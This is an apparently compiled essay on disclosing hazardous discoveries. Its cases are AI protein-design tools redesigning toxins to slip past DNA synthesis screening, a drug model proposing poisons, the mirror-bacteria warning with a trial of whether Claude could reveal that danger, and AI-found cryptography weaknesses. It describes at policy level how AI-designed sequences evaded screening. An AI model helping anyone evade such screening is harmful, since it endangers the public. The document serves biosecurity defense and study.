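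Government lists of dangerous agents don't include the DNA sequences that screening should look for. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organizations, compiles those sequences as part of its work, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Screening software works well on ordinary sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent developers a set of test sequences without the answers, and *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones.

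Better software helps only where companies use it, and many don't. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites cost as a major reason. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts that screening in the United States remained largely voluntary for decades, even after a supplier sold someone a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without properly vetting the order. A federal framework issued in 2024 tied research funding to buying from companies that screen, but the government was already rewriting it when the *Science* paper appeared.

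The software also relies on dangerous proteins resembling ones already on the list. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. An average protein has about 300, so there are 20³⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁹⁰, possible chains of that length. The order of the amino acids determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. But quite different chains can fold into similar shapes.

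AI protein-design tools can propose new chains for a shape that a scientist wants, which is useful for developing medicines. Applied to a toxin, they might produce a protein that still works but differs so much from the entry on the list that screening software could miss it. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

Companies had already adapted to a milder version of this problem. When biologists began routinely rewriting DNA in ways that left the protein unchanged, every company had to start comparing proteins as well as DNA. Tessa Alexanian, one of the project's authors, described that change in a Microsoft Research podcast and expects screening to need further changes as AI tools improve.

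### A confidential repair

Horvitz needed a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He asked Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist at Microsoft, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that it kept its shape but got past screening. Working only on computers, they designed thousands of versions of the poison ricin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the sequences through their screening software, which failed to flag them.

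*The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, lists an internal report dated October 27, 2023. Horvitz and Wittmann showed their findings to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the discovery the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

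After consulting Microsoft's security staff, the researchers formed an emergency response team of the kind that handles software flaws, and kept the weakness secret while they worked on a patch. Jacob Beal, whose employer makes screening software, asked whom they could safely tell. The group decided to tell people who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because keeping it secret from them would protect nothing.

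The first patch took a week or two, but software tuned to catch redesigned ricin might still miss other redesigned proteins. The team therefore built a larger test and spent about ten months working confidentially. Around July 2024, James Diggans of Twist, who also chairs the industry consortium, told its members about the weakness and where to get the updated software. A preprint that omitted many details followed in December 2024. *Science* published the paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on October 2, 2025.

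Wittmann said the team spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. The delay probably harmed defenders little, because the companies had the patch long before the paper came out. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument for telling a software vendor about a flaw before disclosing it publicly therefore applies well here, although this patch only partly fixed the flaw.

### What the patches caught

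The larger test covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The team designed roughly 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and ran them through four screening tools.

Before the updates, one tool flagged only about 23 percent of the variants, and detection of redesigned ricin sometimes fell to zero, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. In the 2024 preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues wrote that "not all" of the tools had been able to detect redesigned sequences reliably, which implies that some could.

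After most of the vendors updated their software, the tools caught an average of 72 percent of all the variants and 97 percent of those most likely to work. The 23 percent figure is one tool's result, while the 97 percent figure is an average for a selected group of variants, so the two are not a direct before-and-after comparison.

The 97 percent figure is the better guide to safety, since a protein that doesn't work is harmless whether or not the software catches it. By that measure, the software missed about 3 percent. But the figure depends on the team's judgment of which variants would work. To judge this, they used software to predict each variant's shape, estimated how reliable the prediction was, and compared the shape with the original protein's.

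Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher who had no part in the Paraphrase Project study, told The Tech (2025) that it was among the first to offer "really clear evidence" of the problem. Alexanian said that scientists working on protein design found its warning much more convincing than earlier ones, which contained little data.

### What nobody tested

Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins, so nobody knows whether they would be poisonous. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that laboratory work would be an important reality check but that the treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. If few of the variants work, the original weakness was less serious than the detection rates suggest. It could also have been more serious, because some variants with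 a low predicted chance of working might work.

Another group of researchers, including Wittmann, used AI to redesign harmless proteins as stand-ins for toxins and tested the results in a laboratory. The results suggested that the AI tools they tried may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and differ enough from the originals to escape the updated software. This is the best available evidence on the danger, but it requires assuming that toxins would behave like the harmless proteins.

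Diggans also said that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and he thought the number of people trying to misuse made-to-order DNA might be close to zero. He is probably right about the past, but a company can refer only the orders it notices, and the worry about catastrophic attacks has always been about a very small number of potential attackers.

### Who may see the withheld material

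Experts gave Horvitz's team contradictory advice about publication. Some said that nobody could build defenses without the details, while others said the details should never be shared. The team submitted its paper to *Science* without the most sensitive material and explained why, but the journal's reviewers asked to see some of it. The team then proposed that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, hold the material and decide who could have it, and *Science* agreed. Horvitz said no scientific publication had used such a system before to manage hazardous information.

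To decide what to withhold, the authors asked how much each item would help a malicious reader who already had everything in public. This allowed them to restore much of what they had cut from the preprint. Alexanian, who is IBBIS's technical lead, described three tiers of withheld material, in order of increasing hazard:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software flagged
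- the computer code for the whole process.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. They need a connection to a recognizable institution or a good explanation for not having one. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian said the process should admit most people with a genuine reason and focus on excluding the few who should not have access, much as DNA companies do with customers. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons and a chance to reply. Accepted applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty not to disclose the material.

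According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the group gave IBBIS an endowment to store the material and run the program in perpetuity. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organization is to take over. The arrangement also allows for the material to be made public once the danger has passed. During the H5N1 dispute, by contrast, officials had tried to withhold details before anyone had arranged for someone to hold them.

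Withholding the sequences and code gives modest protection, because the AI tools were already public and a skilled person could repeat the work. It mainly hinders people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could use the sequences or code but could not produce them. It is therefore reasonable as long as honest researchers can get the material without much trouble.

Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist in Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025) that the patches worked in the cases tested but did not solve the problem completely or in general. He saw the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that such defenses are weak. He is right that a defense is fragile if it depends on attackers not knowing where it fails. But the withheld code also produces redesigned toxins, which would be a good reason to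 restrict it even if screening software were excellent, because not every company uses such software.

Another weakness of the arrangement is that IBBIS is not fully independent of the research. Alexanian is an author of the paper, and the group that led the study also funded the access program. A scientist who wants to challenge the findings must therefore apply to an organization with a stake in them. The conflict is milder than in the botulinum toxin case, where the discoverers held the only samples, and the expert committee reduces it further. Knowing how many requests IBBIS has received and refused would help outsiders judge whether the system is fair, but IBBIS has apparently not published those numbers.

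### Changes in 2026

The team used the arrangement again in July 2026, leaving the detailed data from a new study with IBBIS. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four updated tools. Two did well without changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions of both did better.

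The study concluded that patched software is effective against widely used design tools. However, its test sequences came from the original project, so it mostly measured newer software against older designs. Diggans had already pointed out in 2025 that the project's AI tools were two years old and wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* uses the project as an example in its case for testing screening software this way.

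Similarity screening will become less useful as AI improves. If AI can eventually design working toxins that have almost nothing in common with natural ones, existing software won't detect them. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would instead predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say early work on such software has begun, but none is ready for companies to use.

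Others want to restrict the AI tools as well as a study's results. In January 2026, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed tiers of access to these tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Horvitz and Wittmann had built their process from tools that anyone could download, a problem that tiered access would address and IBBIS can't. But Wittmann prefers to put safeguards around the whole process of making a protein rather than inside each AI model, because a model that can design useful proteins can also design harmful ones.

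In February, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on certain infectious disease data, similar to those on sensitive health records, to keep the data from helping AI design deadly viruses. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how such rules might have hindered the response to an emergency. The Paraphrase Project offers little guidance on this because the few software developers and DNA companies that most needed its results got them early, whereas in a pandemic, thousands of scientists might need restricted data within days.

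### The Urbina demonstration of 2022

Horvitz's group could offer a fix along with its warning, but an earlier and more famous warning came without one. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that a model for discovering medicines could also propose poisons. Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that had been invited to a Swiss conference on security threats from new chemistry and biology to talk about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The researchers wrote that they had never considered the question, and they ran the experiment to answer it.

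The model proposed 40,000 molecules that met Urbina and colleagues' criteria, including known chemical weapons. The team published that general result but did not openly publish the structures, and they made none of the molecules. David Relman, a Stanford researcher, told Michigan Public that the team thought the molecules were far too dangerous to make and meant the paper as a warning.

Ekins told WRAL TechWire that "you could almost hear a pin drop" when he presented the work in Switzerland. After the paper went viral, he met officials from the White House science office, the CIA, and the Defense and State Departments. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Lentzos said she hoped the work would be a starting point for policy. According to Tech Policy Press, the paper's suggestions included limiting access to models open to misuse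 and setting up a hotline for reporting abuse to the authorities.

Urbina's paper proposed measures for others to carry out, whereas the Paraphrase team brought its findings to companies that could install a patch. The benefit of Urbina's paper therefore depended on what governments and developers did next, while the idea became public immediately. Urbina's team protected the data but created an idea hazard and an attention hazard.

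How much harm that could do is uncertain. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, remarking that the world already has enough such weapons. This is a strong objection to treating the list of molecules as a new catastrophic threat, since an attacker who can make a known poison has little need for an untested one. The objection is weaker if new poisons would be harder for authorities to recognize or control. The experiment could not settle this question, because a computer's prediction that a molecule is toxic does not show that anyone could make it or that it would work.

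## Mirror life: warning of a danger before it can be built

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody could make them yet, whereas Urbina's team already had a list of suspected poisons when it published its warning, and Fouchier already had a virus. Some of the 38 scientists had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. The group first examined the danger privately, then decided that publishing its analysis was safer than keeping it secret.

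### Why handedness matters

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the same parts as an ordinary bacterium, but all reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

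A mirror bacterium would work as well on its own as the ordinary bacterium it copied. The danger is in how it would interact with other organisms, because living things recognize one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

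The immune system's first line of defense relies on receptors that fit molecules found on ordinary bacteria. These receptors would fit a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules badly, and later defenses such as antibodies depend on that first response. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, coauthor James Smith described a rare inherited disorder that disables many of the same receptors. About 30 percent of people with it die before the age of two. He said a mirror bacterium could kill without a toxin, just by growing unchecked in the body.

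Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It might therefore spread like an invasive species and infect people, animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they did not predict that this would happen.

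Chemists have made mirror-image DNA and proteins, but nobody has made a mirror organism that can reproduce. Adamala and colleagues thought that was at least a decade away and would need large investments. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. Smith said most synthetic biologists in the field expected 10 to 30 years, or less if somebody spent $500 million to $1 billion. Smith added that these estimates did not fully allow for help from AI. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the longest estimates now deserve less weight.

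### The private assessment

Chemists at Purdue University had already raised the basic worry after a team announced the first mirror-image protein in 1992. They pointed out briefly that natural organisms could not attack an escaped mirror organism. Few people pursued the point, because mirror organisms seemed a remote prospect.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how mirror life became a research goal and then a cause for alarm. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects that the US National Science Foundation could fund. Mirror bacteria were a favorite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells. He recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Adamala shared a grant to explore the technology, and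 government funders in China and Germany supported related work.

That same year, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt came to fear that mirror life could be catastrophic, but he was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, so he asked ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew, and they couldn't either.

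Szilard had faced the same difficulty with the chain reaction, since nobody could check the idea without hearing it. Esvelt and Relman limited the idea's spread by approaching people one at a time. By early 2024 their conversations had grown into an organized investigation that included Adamala and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak. The organizers asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw little to worry about, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the steps that have to happen before it makes them.

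Asking experts to refute the hypothesis was a better test than asking them to support it, and most of the authors said they had started out skeptical. But the organizers chose whom to ask, and scientists who had not heard about the work could not object to it. The private stage could therefore catch obvious errors but could not show that immunologists or ecologists in general would agree.

In the second half of 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, American research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said they were trying "to not blindside anybody".

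### Could others have had the idea?

Shortly before the report came out, Esvelt tested whether biologists using AI could work out the danger for themselves. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes the test. Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the coming report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of a common bacterium. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, while the other two had only the web.

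On a 100-point scale based on the group's findings, the AI users averaged about 28 and the other two about 43. A 2010 magazine article on mirror life scored 36. When Esvelt himself questioned Claude, trying not to give hints, its answer scored 80. When he questioned a smaller model the same way, its answer scored 5.

The trial can't show whether AI helped, because only two people worked without it and an AI model did the grading. It is better evidence that the danger was not obvious, even to trained biologists who could search the web. If so, the group was about to give many readers an idea they would not have had. Esvelt's own result also suggests that people who already suspect a danger can learn far more from an AI model than people who don't, so publishing the suspicion could help readers get the remaining details from a model.

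A developer with advance warning ran an even smaller trial, and its model also failed to reveal the danger to people who did not already know of it. Nobody can properly repeat these trials with newer models, because those models may have learned about mirror life from the published report. Esvelt suggests testing newer models with other dangers that specialists have kept private. A specialist could train one AI system to recognize a secret threat and watch for signs that a new model might reveal it. This would warn developers without publishing the threat, but the monitoring system would contain the secret and so need protection.

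### Why the group chose openness

Along with the *Science* article, the group released the 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024). In the report, the group acknowledged that publishing it would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. The group gave two reasons for publishing anyway.

One reason to warn people publicly was that well-meaning scientists were already working toward mirror bacteria. If nobody objected, they would probably succeed eventually, and they might make the bacteria hardier just to make them easier to grow. An accident could then cause irreversible harm. Secrecy would not have prevented this, because the scientists would not have known there was a danger to avoid.

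The other reason was that almost nobody could misuse the warning yet. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialized supplies. A malicious group would struggle to do that alone, but would find it much easier if respectable laboratories did most of the work first. Those who issued the warning therefore wanted these laboratories to stop while the barriers were still high.

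The mirror life case is a strong argument for early warning. When Adamala and colleagues published, probably nobody was in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Scientists and funders could act on the warning immediately by dropping the project. They would also give up little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Szilard's colleagues faced a harder choice, because fission could provide both energy and a weapon that governments wanted.

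The first effects were what the group had hoped for. Smith said everyone who had declared an interest in making mirror life was now saying that nobody should make it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charitable funders announced that they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.

### The objection that it tells attackers where to look

Mirror bacteria will become easier to make as technology improves, and the technical report will still be available. In 20 years, an attacker may have much better tools and can learn from the report which organism leading biologists feared most. Smith said that malicious actors were now his main concern. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who coauthored the *Science* article, thought the danger might come sooner. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he said that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from what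 scientists had already published.

Church also worried about leaving the field to "the bad guys", as he put it in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). He would rather track purchases of the materials needed to make mirror life. Unlike a voluntary halt, tracking would reach people who ignore scientific norms, but it would depend on suppliers everywhere taking part.

The objection is stronger against the full technical report than against the short *Science* article, which was enough to alert scientists and funders. The group could have put the most specific parts of the report under managed access, as the Paraphrase team did with its code. But a warning without detailed evidence might have convinced few people, since most of the authors had themselves needed convincing. Critics around the world also needed the analysis to look for mistakes.

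Even the case for publishing the idea depends on what governments and scientists do next. The group argued that a sustained effort could keep the barriers high. If that effort is not kept up, publication will have gained some years but also left future attackers better informed.

### Disagreement about the danger

Some scientists doubt that mirror life is close or especially dangerous. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, ranked them about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, but he wanted more study.

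The main ecological objection to the warning is that a mirror organism would find little to eat. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* explains that organisms mostly digest nutrients of their own handedness. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modeling that suggests natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Adamala and colleagues had already argued that some nutrients have no handedness, and that enough of these exist in nature and inside living bodies to support growth.

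The worst case depends on mirror bacteria taking over soil and oceans, which would be less likely if the modeling is right. But *Microbial Primer*, a short 2026 review of mirror bacteria, argues that a host whose immune system can't clear them would provide warmth and plenty of suitable food. A mirror bacterium that does badly in soil could therefore still be deadly to people or animals that encounter it.

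Other critics point out that some carbohydrates occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and that the immune system can recognize both. This is good evidence that the immune system could detect a mirror bacterium to some degree, but it does not show that the body could clear an infection, because people born without one important part of the immune system can die even though the other parts work.

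Esvelt told Ornes that the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst, and that nobody had seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could destroy everything. He seems too confident, because the objections make a global catastrophe less certain, though they do not show that mirror life would be safe.

### Where research should stop

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that governments prevent the production of a few late precursors, such as a complete mirror genome. They wanted no new limits on most work with mirror molecules, which may become longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Experts at a British meeting in January 2025 drew a similar distinction between individual molecules and anything that can replicate itself. The meeting's summary, the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025),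 warned that banning everything called "mirror life" could end useful research.

The hardest case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror version, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that mirror ribosomes could make medicines more efficiently and would still be far from a living organism. They disagree about how much work would remain, and answering that precisely in public would mean listing the remaining steps. Even a debate about the safety limit can therefore create an information hazard.

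*How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025) describes a proposal by John Evans and four colleagues for a series of decision points instead of a fixed limit. Scientists would weigh the risks at each point before continuing. This approach could adapt if the risks turned out to be higher or lower than expected, but it would work only if somebody had the authority to stop the research. There is also still interest in making mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that a speaker at symposia in Japan presented estimates of its economic value and possible uses in drugs and materials, while others discussed the risks.

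### The official response in 2025 and 2026

The warning led to several meetings in 2025, including in Paris in June and Manchester in September. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) list these meetings and the official responses in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

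In February 2026, NTI and a Chinese arms control association jointly called for international safeguards. The same month, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) said mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm but that mirror molecules were not a focus of concern. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to set limits.

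The agreement is broad, but its sources are not independent of one another. The WHO document relies heavily on the *Science* article. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that Smith directs and Coefficient Giving helps fund. The published record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), reports what participants said and is not a formal finding by the academies. The fund also supported an October 2025 workshop in Washington, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. The public scrutiny paid for by the people who raised the alarm was useful, but a review by scientists with no connection to them would carry more weight.

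The firmest government action came in July 2026, when the United States included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But as of September, Huxiu reported, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and some scientists thought a ban was premature. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (RAND, 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues advise the United States to start work on laws and treaties now because these take so long to put in place.

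### Studying the defense without the organism

The group assessed possible defenses without making a mirror bacterium. It drew on experiments with mirror proteins, evidence from people with immune disorders, and ordinary bacteria that can grow on nutrients without handedness. It concluded that treatments might protect some people but could not stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the environment.

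WHO explains that most antibiotics depend on the handedness of their targets, so only a few existing ones would work against mirror bacteria. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but making and distributing them would take time, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Researchers could reach this conclusion without designing a mirror bacterium, because it depends more on the scale of the task than on the details of a particular organism. Kalra and colleagues therefore treat countermeasures as a limited backup to prevention.

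Detection is a more promising subject for safe research. Participants in the British meeting said that existing health surveillance would miss mirror life because it recognizes only natural handedness. MacKenzie and colleagues propose using dyes that give off light that twists in different directions depending on the handedness of the molecules they attach to. Researchers still need to test the method, and could do so on a left-handed form of DNA that occurs in ordinary cells. The method would help defenders without bringing anyone closer to a mirror organism.

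The British participants also concluded that "we won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Experiments with separate molecules can show whether an immune cell responds to them, but not how fast a whole mirror bacterium would grow in an animal, whether a weakened immune response would stop it, or how soon predators would become able to eat it. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe therefore rest largely on expert judgment.

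That uncertainty matters little in deciding whether to create mirror bacteria. The expected benefits are small, so even a modest chance of global disaster is reason enough not to. The uncertainty matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on detectors and antibiotics, or how closely to monitor laboratories that work with mirror molecules, because those measures cost money and the government can't tell how likely it is to need them.

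## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies published almost no evidence, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had published 299 pages of it. The companies had told the US government first. The government then urged organizations to replace their older cryptography quickly, without naming which of it was weak.

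Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker impossibly long to solve. A weakness in the mathematics means an attack takes less work than people believed. The attack may still be impractical, or it may become easy enough to expose everyone's messages. Cryptographers may call an algorithm "broken" in either case, which confuses people who use the word in its ordinary sense.

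A replacement for much of the older cryptography already existed. Engineers have long expected quantum computers, which are still under development, to eventually solve some of the mathematical problems that today's cryptography relies on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Organizations had been switching to it slowly because they thought they had years left.

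### What the government and the companies announced

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, issued the first public warning on December 2. It told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could decrypt it.

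In a calmer statement the same day, NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two AI companies, supported the call to switch. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Newsweek that such a warning from the agency was "quite rare" (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

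Many readers connected NSA's warning with the wrong research. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published papers on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as a response to those papers. If that had been right, the government would have been telling people to switch faster to algorithms that had just come into doubt.

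On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and was still confident in its post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, pointed out that this sentence seemed to cover only the published papers, not the private discoveries (Soghoian (2026), *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

Anthropic (2026) posted the joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. The two companies said they had separately found the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics in recent months, and that these were unrelated to the published papers. The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had planned to switch their own systems in several years' time, but would instead do so in the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical ones.

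They did not name any algorithms or say whether both companies had found the same weaknesses, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies released about as much information as a defender needs to choose a remedy. An organization can replace threatened cryptography without knowing how the attack works, but it has to know that the replacement is sound. An attacker can learn from the same information that the older cryptography is worth searching for weaknesses. Frank had made a similar choice about the Nth Country Experiment when he disclosed that it had succeeded but withheld the design.

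Outsiders have one partial check on the companies' account, which is the comments of Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. After the NSA briefed his agency, he said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) takes his comments from the Financial Times. The companies are unlikely to have exaggerated, since a second government agrees with them, though Whitehouse did not explain how his agency reached its view.

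### Press reports of a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention any pause in their research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), The New York Times reported on December 3, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

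Reuters reported further details on December 6, in a story that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two unnamed people said that Google had paused too, and that NSA was considering new rules for the whole industry. Under those rules, people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies might need government security clearances, NSA might see any significant code-breaking discovery first, and companies might have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

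The reports disagree about several important facts:

- **Whether everyone paused.** Reuters's sources said all three companies had. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for Axios that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether all of them had agreed.
- **When the pause began.** The Times reported that the request came in recent weeks. According to Reuters, Anthropic had stopped in October and Google in November. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, gives similar dates but also writes that the order came just before the December 2 warning, which can't be right if the companies stopped because of it.
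- **How firm the new rules are.** Wheatley writes that NSA "intends" to require clearances. The Reuters story he is summarizing describes this only as a possibility.
- **How far the work had got.** VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He includes Google, "to a lesser extent", among the companies making fast progress, while only Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly said that they found weaknesses.

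Some kind of pause probably took place, since several news organizations reported it and nobody involved has denied it. When it started and how extensive it was are much less certain. VandeHei adds that the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, but he doesn't identify his sources.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to discussing the matter openly when he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" in a podcast broadcast on December 6. He said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when", but Reuters did not quote him confirming a pause.

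### Software flaws are easier to repair

Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the company that makes the software privately, gives it a fixed time to repair the flaw, commonly 90 days, and then publishes the details. The deadline discourages the company from ignoring the problem, and publication lets others check the repair.

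Anthropic tried a version of this on a larger scale in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, so Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

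On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations therefore had a head start of about two months, which is long enough to repair many software flaws. A long list of unrepaired flaws is itself dangerous, so the share of flaws repaired is a better measure of such a program than the number found.

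Project Glasswing gave a dangerous tool to people who could use it to repair their own products. The cryptography findings offered no such opportunity, because nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics. Engineers have to replace the algorithm everywhere it is used, but no single company controls all those places, and two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it. The NSA also warned that some devices use cryptography built into their hardware to check that their software is genuine. Owners may be unable to update that cryptography and may have to replace the device.

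Official deadlines indicate roughly how long it takes to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms. According to Otto, an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Even the ambitious federal deadline is years away, whereas a software company typically gets three months to fix a reported flaw.

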